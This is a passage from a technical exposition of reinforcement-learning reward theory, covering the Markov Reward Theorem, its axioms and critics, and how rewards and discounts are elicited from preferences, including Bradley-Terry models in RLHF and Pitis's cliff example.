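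That number is useless if there are millions of environments, but environments often have parts in common. Twenty yes-or-no features that never change allow over a million environments, but 40 simple laws, each giving the value of one feature, can describe them all. An agent that rules out laws instead of whole environments gets a bound proportional to the number of laws. In ordinary MDPs, optimistic methods keep a range of plausible values for each transition probability and plan using the most favourable ones. Neustroev and de Weerdt reported in *Generalized Optimistic Q-Learning with Provable Efficiency* that every algorithm then proven to learn efficiently without building a model of the environment relied on optimism.

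Optimism is still no better by the standard of expected utility. With weights of one half and a discount of 0.9, staying at home is the right choice, and the optimistic agent loses 1.5 on average in exchange for a guarantee that adds nothing to expected utility under those weights. An agent with a weight above about 0.66 on $\nu_1$ would make the trip without any optimism. So would a more patient agent, since at $\gamma = 0.99$ a weight of 0.09 is enough. Optimism is therefore most useful when the agent plans over too short a horizon or when nobody trusts the prior, because the expected utility that the agent maximizes is then not the one the designer wants.

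It can also be fatal. The guarantees concern optimal behaviour from whatever situation the agent has reached, so Sunehag and Hutter note that an agent able to destroy itself would satisfy them by doing so, because no later action could be better than any other. They also describe a choice between two actions, one leading to the highest reward for ever and the other to the lowest. The agent has no way to tell which is which, so it cannot guarantee a good outcome. As a partial remedy, they suggest first excluding every action that would be disastrous in some possible environment and then being optimistic about the rest, though this would exclude both actions in that example.

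## Testing a goal against the five axioms

Sunehag and Hutter took the rewards as given and asked how a rational agent should act on them, whereas Bowling and colleagues start from the goal and ask when some reward expresses it. They make Sutton's hypothesis precise through four assumptions, without confirming or refuting it, and prove that, on this reading, every goal that satisfies five axioms has a Markov reward. A designer who cannot find a reward for a goal can therefore look for the axiom that the goal violates.

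### The hypothesis as four assumptions

In this framework, a transition $t$ is an observation and the action the agent takes in response, and a history is a finite sequence of transitions. The empty history is $\varepsilon$. The history $t \cdot h$ is $t$ followed by the history $h$, and $t \cdot A$ is the lottery $A$ with $t$ added to the front of every history in it.

Assumption 1 is that a goal is a preference relation over lotteries (probability distributions) on finite histories, including impossible ones. The dispatcher therefore needs preferences that cover even a history in which a robot delivers the same parcel twice.

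Assumption 2 extends the goal to policies. In a given environment, a policy $\pi$ produces a lottery $D_n^\pi$ over histories of $n$ steps. Under the goal, $\pi_1$ ranks at least as high as $\pi_2$ if there is some $N$ such that $D_n^{\pi_1} \succsim D_n^{\pi_2}$ for every $n \ge N$. The preference between the two lotteries may change at horizons shorter than $N$.

Assumption 3 defines the return. Each transition has a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, and the expected return of $\pi$ over $n$ steps is

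$$V_n^\pi = E\big[r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3) + \dots\big],$$

with $n$ terms in the sum. The reward ranks $\pi_1$ at least as high as $\pi_2$ if $V_n^{\pi_1} \ge V_n^{\pi_2}$ from some $N$ on. Assumption 4 then says what "well thought of" means: for every goal there are an $r$ and a $\gamma$ that rank the policies exactly as the goal does.

The "from some $N$ on" clause lets one definition cover several kinds of task. Suppose there is no discounting and one policy earns nothing for 50 steps and then 1 per step, while another earns 0.9 per step from the start. After 500 steps, the first policy's total reward is higher and stays higher, so the policy with the higher average reward ranks first, as it should in a task that never ends. A discount of 0 marks the end of an episode, because later rewards don't count.

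The clause also has some odd effects. A policy whose running total alternates forever between 1 and −1 cannot be ranked against one whose total stays at 0, although the dispatcher can compare any two lotteries. With a constant discount of 0.5, a policy that earns 2 at once and nothing afterwards has the same infinite-horizon discounted return as one that earns 1 at every step. Under Assumption 3 the first policy is strictly better, because the second's total is below 2 after any finite number of steps, whereas most textbooks would call the two tied. Bowling and colleagues describe their rule as just one simple way of handling endless tasks and point to alternatives by Pitis and others.

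### A reward that needs the whole history

The vNM axioms alone are enough to produce a reward of sorts. If the dispatcher's preferences satisfy them, there is a utility $u$ for every history, and we can define the reward for a transition as the change in utility that it brings about:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

Without discounting, these rewards sum to $u(h) - u(\varepsilon)$ because the intermediate utilities cancel. Maximizing expected return is then the same as maximizing expected utility. Bowling and colleagues call this a trivial way for the hypothesis to hold.

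Its drawback is that the reward $r(t;h)$ depends on everything that happened before $t$. For the dispatcher who counts a delivery only after a scan, the handover to the customer is worth 10 if a scan happened earlier and 0 otherwise, so one bit of memory is enough to compute the reward. An arbitrary utility requires a complete record of the past, and Bowling and colleagues add that the reward may be impossible for a bounded agent or a bounded observer to compute.

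### Temporal γ-indifference

To get a reward that depends on the latest transition only, Bowling and colleagues need an axiom that links the utilities of different histories. They start from an informal statement: the dispatcher prefers $t \cdot A$ to $t \cdot B$ by $\gamma(t)$ times as much as $A$ to $B$. In terms of utility,

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big).$$

An axiom about preferences should not mention utilities, so the next steps get rid of them. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives

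$$u(t \cdot A) + \gamma(t)\,u(B) = \gamma(t)\,u(A) + u(t \cdot B).$$

The coefficients on each side add up to $1 + \gamma(t)$. If we divide by that sum, they become probabilities, and each side is the expected utility of a lottery. Equal utility means indifference, so the statement becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

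This is temporal γ-indifference, which must hold for all lotteries $A$ and $B$ and every transition $t$.

In the errand example, let $t$ be the street, which has a discount of 0.7 and no reward. Let $A$ be an immediate delivery, worth 10, and $B$ a lost parcel, worth 0. The probabilities are $1/1.7$ and $0.7/1.7$, or about 59% and 41%. One lottery gives a 59% chance of a delivery by way of the street and a 41% chance of an immediate loss. The other gives a 59% chance of a loss by way of the street and a 41% chance of an immediate delivery. Both are worth 4.12, so the dispatcher is indifferent.

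When $\gamma(t) = 1$, the histories $A$ and $B$ are equally likely, and the axiom requires the dispatcher not to care which one $t$ delays, even if one is far better than the other. When $\gamma(t) = 0$, the axiom reduces to $t \cdot A \sim t \cdot B$, so nothing after $t$ matters.

The factor may differ between transitions, but for a given $t$ it has to be the same for every $A$ and $B$. The scanning goal has no such factor. Let $t$ be the scan, $A$ a delivery and $B$ the empty history. Without a scan, the dispatcher is indifferent between $A$ and $B$, so their utilities differ by 0. After a scan, their utilities differ by 10, and no factor multiplied by 0 gives 10.

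### The Markov Reward Theorem

The theorem says that a preference relation satisfies the four vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a utility $u$, a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ such that the expectation of $u$ ranks lotteries as the preferences do, $u(\varepsilon) = 0$, and

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every transition $t$ and history $h$.

The proof is short. The vNM theorem supplies a utility, and since we may add any constant to it, we can choose the one with $u(\varepsilon) = 0$. Define $r(t)$ as $u(t)$, the utility of the history that consists of $t$ alone. Now apply the fifth axiom with $A = h$ and $B = \varepsilon$. Translating the indifference back into utilities and multiplying by $1 + \gamma(t)$, we get

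$$u(t \cdot h) + \gamma(t)\,u(\varepsilon) = \gamma(t)\,u(h) + u(t).$$

The second term is zero and $u(t)$ is $r(t)$, which leaves the equation in the theorem.

For the converse, suppose the equation holds. Averaging over the histories in a lottery $A$ gives $u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)\,u(A) = r(t)$. The right-hand side does not depend on $A$, so the left-hand side has the same value for any other lottery $B$. Setting the two values equal and reversing the steps of the derivation above then gives the fifth axiom.

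Applying the equation repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives $r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3)$, which is the return in Assumption 3. The expected utility of $D_n^\pi$ is therefore $V_n^\pi$, so the goal and the reward rank all policies in the same order in any environment.

The reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive number. A vNM utility can usually also take an added constant, but here $u(\varepsilon) = 0$ fixes that constant. Adding 1 to every reward would change the preference by making longer histories more attractive relative to shorter ones. The discount is unique too, unless the dispatcher is indifferent between all lotteries, in which case any discount works.

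The later version of the paper links to a formalization of the theorem in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, had already done the same for the vNM theorem with a finite set of outcomes. These checks leave little room for doubt about the mathematics, so any dispute has to be about the assumptions and axioms.

### Memorylessness, additivity and path-obliviousness

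Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar result a year earlier by adding one of three axioms to vNM. They work with a known set of states and consider only histories in which each transition starts where the previous one ended.

Memorylessness requires that $A \succsim B$ exactly when $t \cdot A \succsim t \cdot B$, so the past never changes the ranking of possible futures. If a robot prefers one road to another at a crossing, it prefers that road however it got there. Under this axiom, $u(A)$ and $u(t \cdot A)$ rank the lotteries $A$ identically. By the vNM theorem, two such utilities can differ only by a positive affine transformation, so $u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(A)$ with $m(t) > 0$. Each transition thus has a reward and a multiplier for everything that follows. The multiplier may exceed 1, as in a quiz where one correct answer doubles all later points. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh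 call an MDP with this kind of return an affine-reward MDP, and show that it has an optimal policy that needs no memory, as long as the values of all policies exist. This is because the past only adds a constant to the objective and multiplies the rest by a positive number, and neither changes which action is best.

Memorylessness allows a goal to rank two bad jobs above two good ones. Suppose a robot does one job in the morning and another in the afternoon. The good morning job is worth 2 and the bad one 1, while the good afternoon job is worth 3 and the bad one 2. The good morning job takes so long that only a tenth of the afternoon's customers are still waiting, so the value of the afternoon job is multiplied by 0.1. After the bad morning job, the multiplier is 1. Two good jobs are then worth $2 + 0.1 \times 3 = 2.3$, and two bad jobs are worth $1 + 2 = 3$. The robot should still choose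 the good afternoon job after either morning job.

Additivity forces the multiplier $m(t)$ to be 1. It says that if two lotteries each contain, with the same probability, a part that begins with the same history, we can replace that beginning with another in both lotteries without changing the preference. The lotteries $\tfrac12 h + \tfrac12\varepsilon$ and $\tfrac12\varepsilon + \tfrac12 h$ are identical, so they are equally good. By additivity, they remain equally good if we put $t$ in front of $h$ in the first and in front of $\varepsilon$ in the second. Therefore $r(t) + m(t)\,u(h) = r(t) + u(h)$, and $m(t) = 1$ whenever $u(h)$ is not zero. The result is a plain sum of rewards. The environment can still introduce an ordinary discount, because a 10% chance that the episode ends at every step has the same effect as a discount of 0.9.

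Path-obliviousness is stricter still, because only the starting and final states matter. The utility of a history is $\phi(\text{end}) - \phi(\text{start})$ for some function $\phi$ of states, called a potential. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess and tennis as examples where only the result counts, and gymnastics and diving as examples where the way of getting there counts too. If the depot has potential 0, the corner 4 and the customer 10, the robot earns 4 for going from the depot to the corner and 6 for continuing to the customer. It loses 4 if it returns from the corner to the depot, so the round trip earns 0 in total, as does any other route that ends where it started.

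| Added to the vNM axioms | Utility of $t \cdot h$ | Limits on the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | any number | none |
| memorylessness | $r(t) + m(t)\,u(h)$ | $m(t) > 0$ |
| temporal γ-indifference | $r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$ | $0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1$ |
| additivity | $r(t) + u(h)$ | none |
| path-obliviousness | $\phi(\text{end}) - \phi(\text{start})$ | none |

The rows for memorylessness and temporal γ-indifference look almost the same. Bowling and colleagues state that the two axioms are equivalent, given the other four, when $\gamma(t)$ may be any number from 0 upwards. This is true for positive discounts but not for zero. If $\gamma(t) = 0$, the dispatcher is indifferent between $t \cdot A$ and $t \cdot B$ for all lotteries $A$ and $B$. By memorylessness, the dispatcher would then have to be indifferent between all lotteries. The appendix proves only for $\gamma(t) > 0$ that temporal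 γ-indifference implies memorylessness, and the version that Bowling and colleagues published in 2023 states the equivalence in the same way. The equivalence can be repaired with a one-way form of memorylessness, in which $A \succsim B$ implies $t \cdot A \succsim t \cdot B$. This form permits a transition after which nothing matters, and together with the vNM axioms it still gives a reward and a multiplier.

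The slip does not affect the Markov Reward Theorem, whose proof works for zero discounts. It does show an advantage of temporal γ-indifference, since a zero discount can make the end of an episode part of the goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh do not need a zero discount because their environment ends the episode.

### The agent's observations and the designer's

So far, transitions have consisted of the agent's own observations and actions. Bowling and colleagues call goals over such histories subjective. But the dispatcher may learn about a damaged parcel from a customer's complaint, which the robot's camera never records. For such cases, Bowling and colleagues define objective goals, where the preferences are over histories of the *designer's* observations. If those preferences satisfy the five axioms, the theorem also gives a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ for each designer observation.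 This covers the usual practice, in which people convey what they want through demonstrations or by ranking examples of behaviour.

The designer still has to send the result to the agent, and the standard interface carries only one number per step, so Bowling and colleagues let the designer apply the discounts before sending the reward. A delivery worth 10 when it happens reaches the robot as a 7 if it came by way of the street. The robot should then add up the rewards without discounting them again. If its learning algorithm applies another discount of 0.7, the delivery counts as 4.9 and the robot pursues a different goal. Sending $r$ and $\gamma$ separately would avoid this, and Bowling and colleagues mention it as a plausible alternative.

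Objective goals also change what it takes to satisfy the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, because the designer's observations may include a record of the past. If the dispatcher's screen shows whether the robot has scanned the parcel, "delivery with the scan light on" and "delivery with the scan light off" are different transitions and can have different rewards. Adding such a record to the state, called state augmentation, may therefore allow a Markov reward for a goal that breaks only this axiom. It doesn't help a goal that breaks independence, because that axiom doesn't refer to transitions.

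### What the theorem settles

Whether the reward hypothesis holds depends heavily on Assumption 1, which treats a goal as preferences over histories. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that if a goal is instead a fixed choice of action for every state, the hypothesis is obviously true, because the reward can be 1 for the chosen action and −1 for any other. Bowling and colleagues find this definition unsatisfying because the goal already lists the right actions, so the agent has nothing left to work out. With preferences over histories, the agent still has to find a policy that brings about the histories it prefers.

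In the theorem, the discount follows from the preferences and may differ from one transition to the next, whereas most reinforcement-learning algorithms assume a constant discount. Pitis had already argued that a fixed discount cannot express every preference we might consider rational. The theorem does not cover hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows.

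The paper's concluding summary is slightly stronger than its theorem. It states that under Assumptions 1 to 4, the hypothesis holds for Markov rewards if and only if the five axioms do. The "if" is correct, but the "only if" can fail, because Assumption 2 compares only histories of the same length, while the axioms also restrict comparisons between histories of different lengths. For example, a dispatcher might rank lotteries by expected number of steps, using expected total reward only to break ties. This ranking violates continuity, because even the smallest chance of a longer history outweighs any reward. But the dispatcher always compares policies over the same number of steps, so the reward decides between them. A Markov reward therefore represents the dispatcher's ordering of policies, even though the preferences violate an axiom. The axioms are sufficient for Assumption 4, but they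 are necessary only if the reward must represent the preferences between *all* lotteries of histories.

Sufficiency is more useful to a designer than necessity. If a goal breaks an axiom, a reward for it may not exist, and in the scanning example the designer can also see from the broken axiom what is missing.

### Reward as notation

If preferences come first, the numbers in a reward function are a way of writing them down. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) develop this idea using the linguistic distinction between syntax, which is the form of an expression and the rules for combining its parts, and semantics, which is what the expression means. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in syntax but describe the same event. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Combining rewards over time and over possible outcomes gives each policy a value, these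 values rank the policies, and the ranking is what the rewards mean. Two reward functions with different numbers therefore express the same goal if they give the same ranking.

On this view, Bowling and colleagues' first two assumptions are part of the semantics. Abel and Ho call them "semantic axioms" and think other choices deserve study. They cite recent work on goals such as keeping the return within a range.

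They want a notation for goals because goals have to be combined, and behaviours do not combine well. They picture a rat that knows two routes, the best one to a big cheese and a small blue one, and the best one to the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the routes may take the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. To get all three, it must combine the goals and then plan again. Notations also differ in how easy they are to compute with. Markov rewards are popular largely because they suit methods such as value iteration, whereas a goal written as a logical formula or a small program can refer to the past more directly.

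Abel and Ho use reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for intermediate progress, as an example of a change of notation that preserves meaning. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might reward every improvement on the previous day's time. If these are the only added rewards, the best plan is to repeatedly get slower and improve again. The penalty for getting slower must therefore equal the reward for improving by the same amount, so the extra rewards must be differences of a potential, as in path-obliviousness.

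In the errand, suppose the potential is 5 at the corner and 0 everywhere else, and we add to each reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one. With a discount of 0.7, the reward for the street is now 3.5 instead of 0, and the reward for going on is 5 instead of 10. The return for the whole route is still $3.5 + 0.7 \times 5 = 7$, and the ranking of the robot's policies doesn't change. But an unfinished trip that stops at the corner is now worth 3.5 instead of 0, so by the uniqueness part of the Markov Reward Theorem, the two rewards express different preferences over histories. They mean the same thing if the meaning of a reward is a policy ordering for complete errands, but not if it is a preference relation over all finite histories.

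### The "third dogma" and its critics

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, lists the reward hypothesis as the third dogma. The paper accepts the theorem, which comes from an earlier paper Abel co-wrote, but objects that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to satisfy all five axioms, usually without checking whether it should.

Their main example concerns completeness. They ask what common currency could measure both a walk on the beach and a breakfast. They quote the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, but must be greater in some respect, such as length or mass. If happiness and justice are like this, a goal that involves both violates completeness.

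Giving both outcomes the same utility does not solve this problem. If the dispatcher were indifferent between the walk and the breakfast, adding a free coffee to the breakfast should make it the preferred option. Someone who finds the two incomparable may still have no preference between them after the coffee is added, even if they prefer the breakfast with coffee to the breakfast without it. Assigning a single number to each outcome cannot represent these preferences.

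Giving up completeness does not mean giving up utilities altogether, since Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without that axiom in 1962. A designer can also require less than Assumption 4 and accept any reward that respects the comparisons the designer does make. Such a reward will rank some pairs of policies that the goal does not rank. This is harmless if the designer would accept either policy, but the ranking comes from the reward function and not from the goal, so it is not evidence of what the designer wanted.

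Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also object to independence, because it excludes risk-sensitive goals. Bowling and colleagues' best argument for independence rests on a weaker condition that follows from it, which they call sequential consistency. If an agent would prefer one continuation to another after a certain history, it should also prefer to plan on that continuation before knowing whether the history will occur. The agent that maximized the median return violated this condition because it preferred to gamble once it was in state C, but at the start it preferred a plan to play safe there. Bowling and colleagues think sequential consistency is much harder to reject than independence. Their argument is persuasive for an agent that decides step by step and cannot commit to a plan, but less so for a designer who fixes the whole policy in advance and cares about the spread of results over many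 runs.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) narrows the independence axiom instead of rejecting it, by applying it only to chance in the environment and not to the agent's own random choices. A goal can then include a bonus for varied behaviour without violating the axioms.

A common objection is that people often violate the vNM axioms, as psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown. Bowling and colleagues answer that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that results from pursuing it. A person may have consistent goals and pursue them badly. This reply shows that inconsistent behaviour is compatible with consistent goals, but it gives no independent reason to believe that people's goals are consistent.

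Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, draw on biology to argue that two of the axioms fail for living things. They say they are not contesting the hypothesis on its own terms, and they concede that a fixed rule can merge several drives, such as hunger and thirst, into one number. But they argue that completeness fails for an organism's ultimate goal of surviving and reproducing, because evolution produces species in separate niches that no single scale can rank. In their view, independence fails for everyday goals such as finding food, because temperature and blood chemistry have lethal limits and so act as constraints to satisfy rather than quantities to maximize.

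The argument about completeness fails against the axiom as Bowling and colleagues use it. Completeness applies to the preferences of one agent or designer over histories, and grass and grasshoppers are not two options in front of the same chooser. Hamidi and Deacon also argue that survival has no complete ordering because it is a pass-or-fail criterion. But pass or fail is a complete ordering with two levels, and ranking lotteries by the probability of survival satisfies all four vNM axioms. A Markov reward can also express this ranking. The fatal transition gets a reward of −1 and a discount of 0, and every other transition gets a reward of 0 and a discount of 1. Every history that contains a death is then worth −1, and every other history is worth 0. The zero discount is essential here because nothing that comes after death can matter.

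The argument about independence is stronger, but lethal limits alone do not establish it. Suppose an animal can eat 1 unit of food a day in safety, or 3 units a day in a place where it has a 10% chance of dying at the end of each day. If food is the reward and death has a discount of 0, the risky place yields $30(1 - 0.9^n)$ units on average over $n$ days, which never exceeds 30. From the 29th day on, the safe place is ahead. An animal that maximizes expected food therefore avoids the danger without any separate constraint, because it would lose all its later meals if it died. But a scalar reward cannot in general express a ceiling on the *probability* of death that holds however much food is on offer. Hamidi and Deacon describe such a goal, foraging within a "survival budget". Whether real animals have such goals or merely place a very high value on staying alive is an empirical question.

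Finally, they argue that an artificial agent has only borrowed its standards of success, because an engineer supplies its reward. An animal's drives, by contrast, trace back to the states its body must maintain, and those states to evolution. The theorem doesn't contradict this. For objective goals, Bowling and colleagues explicitly place the preferences with the designer, and the theorem translates them into rewards without implying that the agent shares them.

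## Working out the reward and the discount from preferences

The Markov Reward Theorem guarantees that a goal satisfying the five axioms has a reward and a discount, but the designer still has to find them. In an appendix, Bowling and colleagues describe an algorithm for finding them with break-even questions like the one about the late parcel. The number of questions depends on the number of different transitions, not on the far larger number of histories.

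### From break-even answers to rewards

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the empty history $\varepsilon$, every single transition $t$, and every history $t \cdot t$ in which the same transition happens twice.
2. Sort the list from worst to best by comparing pairs.
3. For each history $h$, find the break-even weight $q(h)$. At this weight, the designer is indifferent between $h$ and a lottery that gives the best history on the list with probability $q(h)$ and the worst one otherwise.
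4. Subtract the weight of the empty history, so that $u(h) = q(h) - q(\varepsilon)$ and the empty history has a utility of zero.
5. Set $r(t) = u(t)$ and $\gamma(t) = u(t \cdot t)/u(t) - 1$.

The formula for the discount follows from the theorem's equation, $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$. When $h = t$, the equation becomes $u(t \cdot t) = (1 + \gamma(t))\,u(t)$.

The third step is a binary search for the weight on the best history. The designer first compares $h$ with an even chance of the best and the worst history. If the designer prefers $h$, we raise the weight on the best history, and if the designer prefers the lottery, we lower it, halving the remaining range each time. Ten questions narrow the weight to a range of about 0.001. (The search step printed in the appendix moves the weight in the wrong direction, so code that copies it will be wrong.) With 100 transitions, the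 list has 201 histories. Sorting them takes roughly 1,300 comparisons, and finding the weights takes about 2,000 more questions, which is a lot to ask of a person.

Suppose a robot has only two transitions, delivering a parcel and charging its battery. The dispatcher likes two deliveries best and two charges least, and gives the break-even weights in the second column.

| History | Weight on the best | Utility | Utility × 20.9 |
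|---|---|---|---|
| deliver, deliver | 1 | 0.909 | 19 |
| deliver | 0.569 | 0.478 | 10 |
| empty | 0.091 | 0 | 0 |
| charge | 0.043 | −0.048 | −1 |
| charge, charge | 0 | −0.091 | −1.9 |

The scale of the rewards is arbitrary, so we can multiply the utilities by 20.9 to get round numbers. A delivery then has a reward of 10 and a charge has a reward of −1. The discounts are $19/10 - 1 = 0.9$ for delivering and $1.9/1 - 1 = 0.9$ for charging.

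We used the dispatcher's three numbers to calculate three others, the two discounts and the ratio of the two rewards. Almost any answers would have produced a result, so the procedure does not test whether the preferences satisfy the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. A test needs a history that we have not used yet, such as charging and then delivering. This history should be worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$, which corresponds to a break-even weight of $(8 + 1.9)/20.9 = 0.474$. If the dispatcher answers accurately and satisfies the other four axioms, any other break-even weight shows that the fifth axiom fails.

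For example, the dispatcher might think that charging before a delivery makes no difference, and answer 0.569, the same as for a delivery alone. Charging would then need a discount of 1.1 before a delivery but 0.9 before another charge, and the axiom allows only one discount per transition. But passing the test does not prove the axiom holds, because a dispatcher who gives a bonus for three deliveries in a row could pass every test with two-step histories.

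### Small and zero rewards

The formula for the discount divides by $u(t)$, so it fails if the reward is zero. In the errand example, taking the street has no reward, and the formula gives 0/0. We can use any other history $h$ instead, as long as its utility is not zero:

$$\gamma(t) = \frac{u(t \cdot h) - u(t)}{u(h)}.$$

If $h$ is a delivery worth 10, the discount for the street is $(7 - 0)/10 = 0.7$. A suitable $h$ exists unless the dispatcher is indifferent between all histories.

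This formula is also better when the reward is merely small. If the dispatcher had answered 0.05 instead of 0.043 for a single charge, the original formula would have given charging a discount of 1.22. With a delivery as $h$, the same mistake gives about 0.89, much closer to the correct 0.9. Errors in the discount can have large effects over long periods. Pitis notes that raising a discount from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards by more than 10%.

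### What comparisons leave open

Most systems that learn from people collect only judgments about which of two things is better. The ranking of the five histories in the table does not determine the rewards, because it also fits a reward of 1 for delivering, −5 for charging and a discount of 0.5. Comparing longer histories narrows the possibilities. With the original numbers, charging six times and then delivering is better than doing nothing, but charging seven times first is worse. With the alternative numbers, charging even once before delivering is worse than doing nothing.

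How much such comparisons reveal about the reward depends on the environment. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) assume a known fixed discount and an error-free ranking of every possible stretch of behaviour. In some environments, this ranking determines the rewards of all possible transitions up to a common positive factor, but in others, the ranking stays the same under any change to the rewards that keeps their order and leaves zeros at zero. If every episode lasts only one step, for instance, there are no sums of rewards to compare, so the ranking gives only the order of the outcomes, which is not enough to choose between risky actions.

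Preferences over lotteries are more informative. Skalse and colleagues show that if people compare lotteries over complete, infinite histories that begin in an initial state, their preferences determine the reward up to a positive factor, potential shaping (with the same potential in every initial state), and changes to transitions the agent can never reach. Bowling and colleagues' procedure also includes unfinished histories, which potential shaping affects, so it leaves only the positive factor undetermined.

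### The Bradley–Terry model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to train language models. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses with a high reward. To get rewards from choices, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people choose response $y_2$ over $y_1$ with probability

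$$P(y_2 \text{ over } y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(y_1) - r(y_2)}}.$$

If the responses are equally good, each wins half the time. If one wins 73% of the time, its reward is higher by 1, and if it wins 88% of the time, its reward is higher by 2. The more consistently people choose one response, the better it is taken to be. The model is the two-option case of the softmax rule that *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* derives from axioms.

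Under this assumption, labellers who make mistakes are more informative than labellers who never do. Skalse and colleagues prove that the exact choice probabilities for all possible stretches of behaviour, together with how noisy the labellers are, determine the reward of every possible transition, including its scale. A perfect labeller would always choose the better option, whether it was slightly or much better. The extra information comes entirely from the assumed relation between reward differences and mistakes, and many other kinds of error would not provide it.

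Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that this assumption is wrong for language models. They compare a response that corrects an obvious spelling error with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. People would choose the corrected version almost every time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. Choice frequencies may reflect how easy it is to see which response is better rather than how much the difference matters. Preference datasets also usually contain only one choice for each pair of responses, which is not enough to estimate a frequency.

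They also prove that no algorithm that uses only error-free comparisons of responses can always find the model its developer likes best. In their example, one model is better by 100 on a medical prompt, and another is better by 0.2 on each of two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far better overall. This is the same problem as with the late parcel, because a model that faces many prompts is like a lottery over responses.

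As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum took more than 25,000 pairs of responses and asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Replacing a broken output with a proper answer about data structures scored 6.34, while making an acceptable answer about the nuclear family slightly more formal and informative scored 0.13. The labellers reported that giving a price took only about 6–10% longer than choosing between two responses.

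The evidence that these prices measure preferences better than the Bradley–Terry model is mixed. A reward trained on prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices, but some advantage is expected because its training and test data were of the same kind. The prices also clustered more tightly than the logistic curve that Whitfill and Slocum derive from the Bradley–Terry model, but that curve describes variation in judgements about a single pair, while the observed distribution combines many pairs. The method also assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a labeller. Break-even questions avoid this assumption, but they require people to think carefully about probabilities.

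### What people compare

A developer can fit the Bradley–Terry model to comparisons of almost anything. Pitis observes that, depending on the method, researchers ask people to compare actions in a given state, parts of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions), complete trajectories or entire policies, often without stating the assumptions this requires.

Preferences between trajectories can be ambiguous because a trajectory's outcome depends partly on luck. In the errand with the widened ditch, the street is the better choice, but a labeller may see one robot get across the yard by luck and another take the street. The first robot had the better outcome, although the second made the better decision. If some labellers judge outcomes and others judge decisions, a reward fitted to all their choices may represent neither view. In Bowling and colleagues' framework, a preference between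 two histories concerns what happened, and risk comes in only through lotteries. A designer who relies on their theorem should therefore ask labellers to ignore how likely the result was.

Comparing policies without a starting state doesn't work either, since one policy may be better in some states and worse in others. Pitis therefore uses *prospects*, each a state paired with a policy to follow from then on. This makes the theory cleaner, but he admits there is no obvious way to ask people about such abstract objects.

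### The Cliff Example

Pitis uses prospects to examine whether a fixed discount is enough. In his main example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. The designer assigns these utilities:

| Start | Plan | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| low | stay forever | 100 |
| middle | stay forever | 0 |
| middle | jump to the low path at once | 80 |
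| middle | stay for one step, then jump | 70 |
| high | stay forever | 50 |
| high | jump to the middle path, then to the low path | 70 |
| high | stay for one step, then jump twice | 60 |

These numbers don't seem irrational, but no fixed discount fits them. On the middle path, jumping at once is 80 better than staying forever. Spending one more step there before jumping reduces the difference to 70, so the discount for that step is $70/80 = 0.875$. On the high path, one more step reduces the difference from 20 to 10, so the discount is 0.5.

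Suppose we use a fixed discount $\gamma$ and choose the rewards to match every utility in the table except those for staying on the middle or high path forever. One step on the middle path must then give a reward of $70 - 80\gamma$, and one step on the high path must give $60 - 70\gamma$. The middle path's reward is larger by $10(1-\gamma)$. Staying forever multiplies each reward by $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the middle path is worth 10 more than the high path, whatever the discount. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the values are −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high path, but the designer's utilities are 0 for the middle path and 50 for the high path.

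If the discount may depend on the state and action, we can match all seven utilities:

| Action | Reward if the discount is always 0.9 | Reward if the discount varies | Varying discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay on low | 10 | 10 | 0.9 |
| jump from middle | −10 | −10 | 0.9 |
| stay on middle | −2 | 0 | 0.875 |
| jump from high | −2 | −2 | 0.9 |
| stay on high | −3 | 25 | 0.5 |

With the varying discount, staying on the high path forever is worth $25/(1-0.5) = 50$ and staying on the middle path is worth 0, as the designer wanted.

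### Pitis's axioms and discounts above 1

Pitis derives this kind of discount from seven axioms. He assumes that preferences between prospects do not depend on the time or on earlier events, and shows that state augmentation can ensure this. The first four axioms are a version of the vNM axioms for lotteries over prospects. The other three are:

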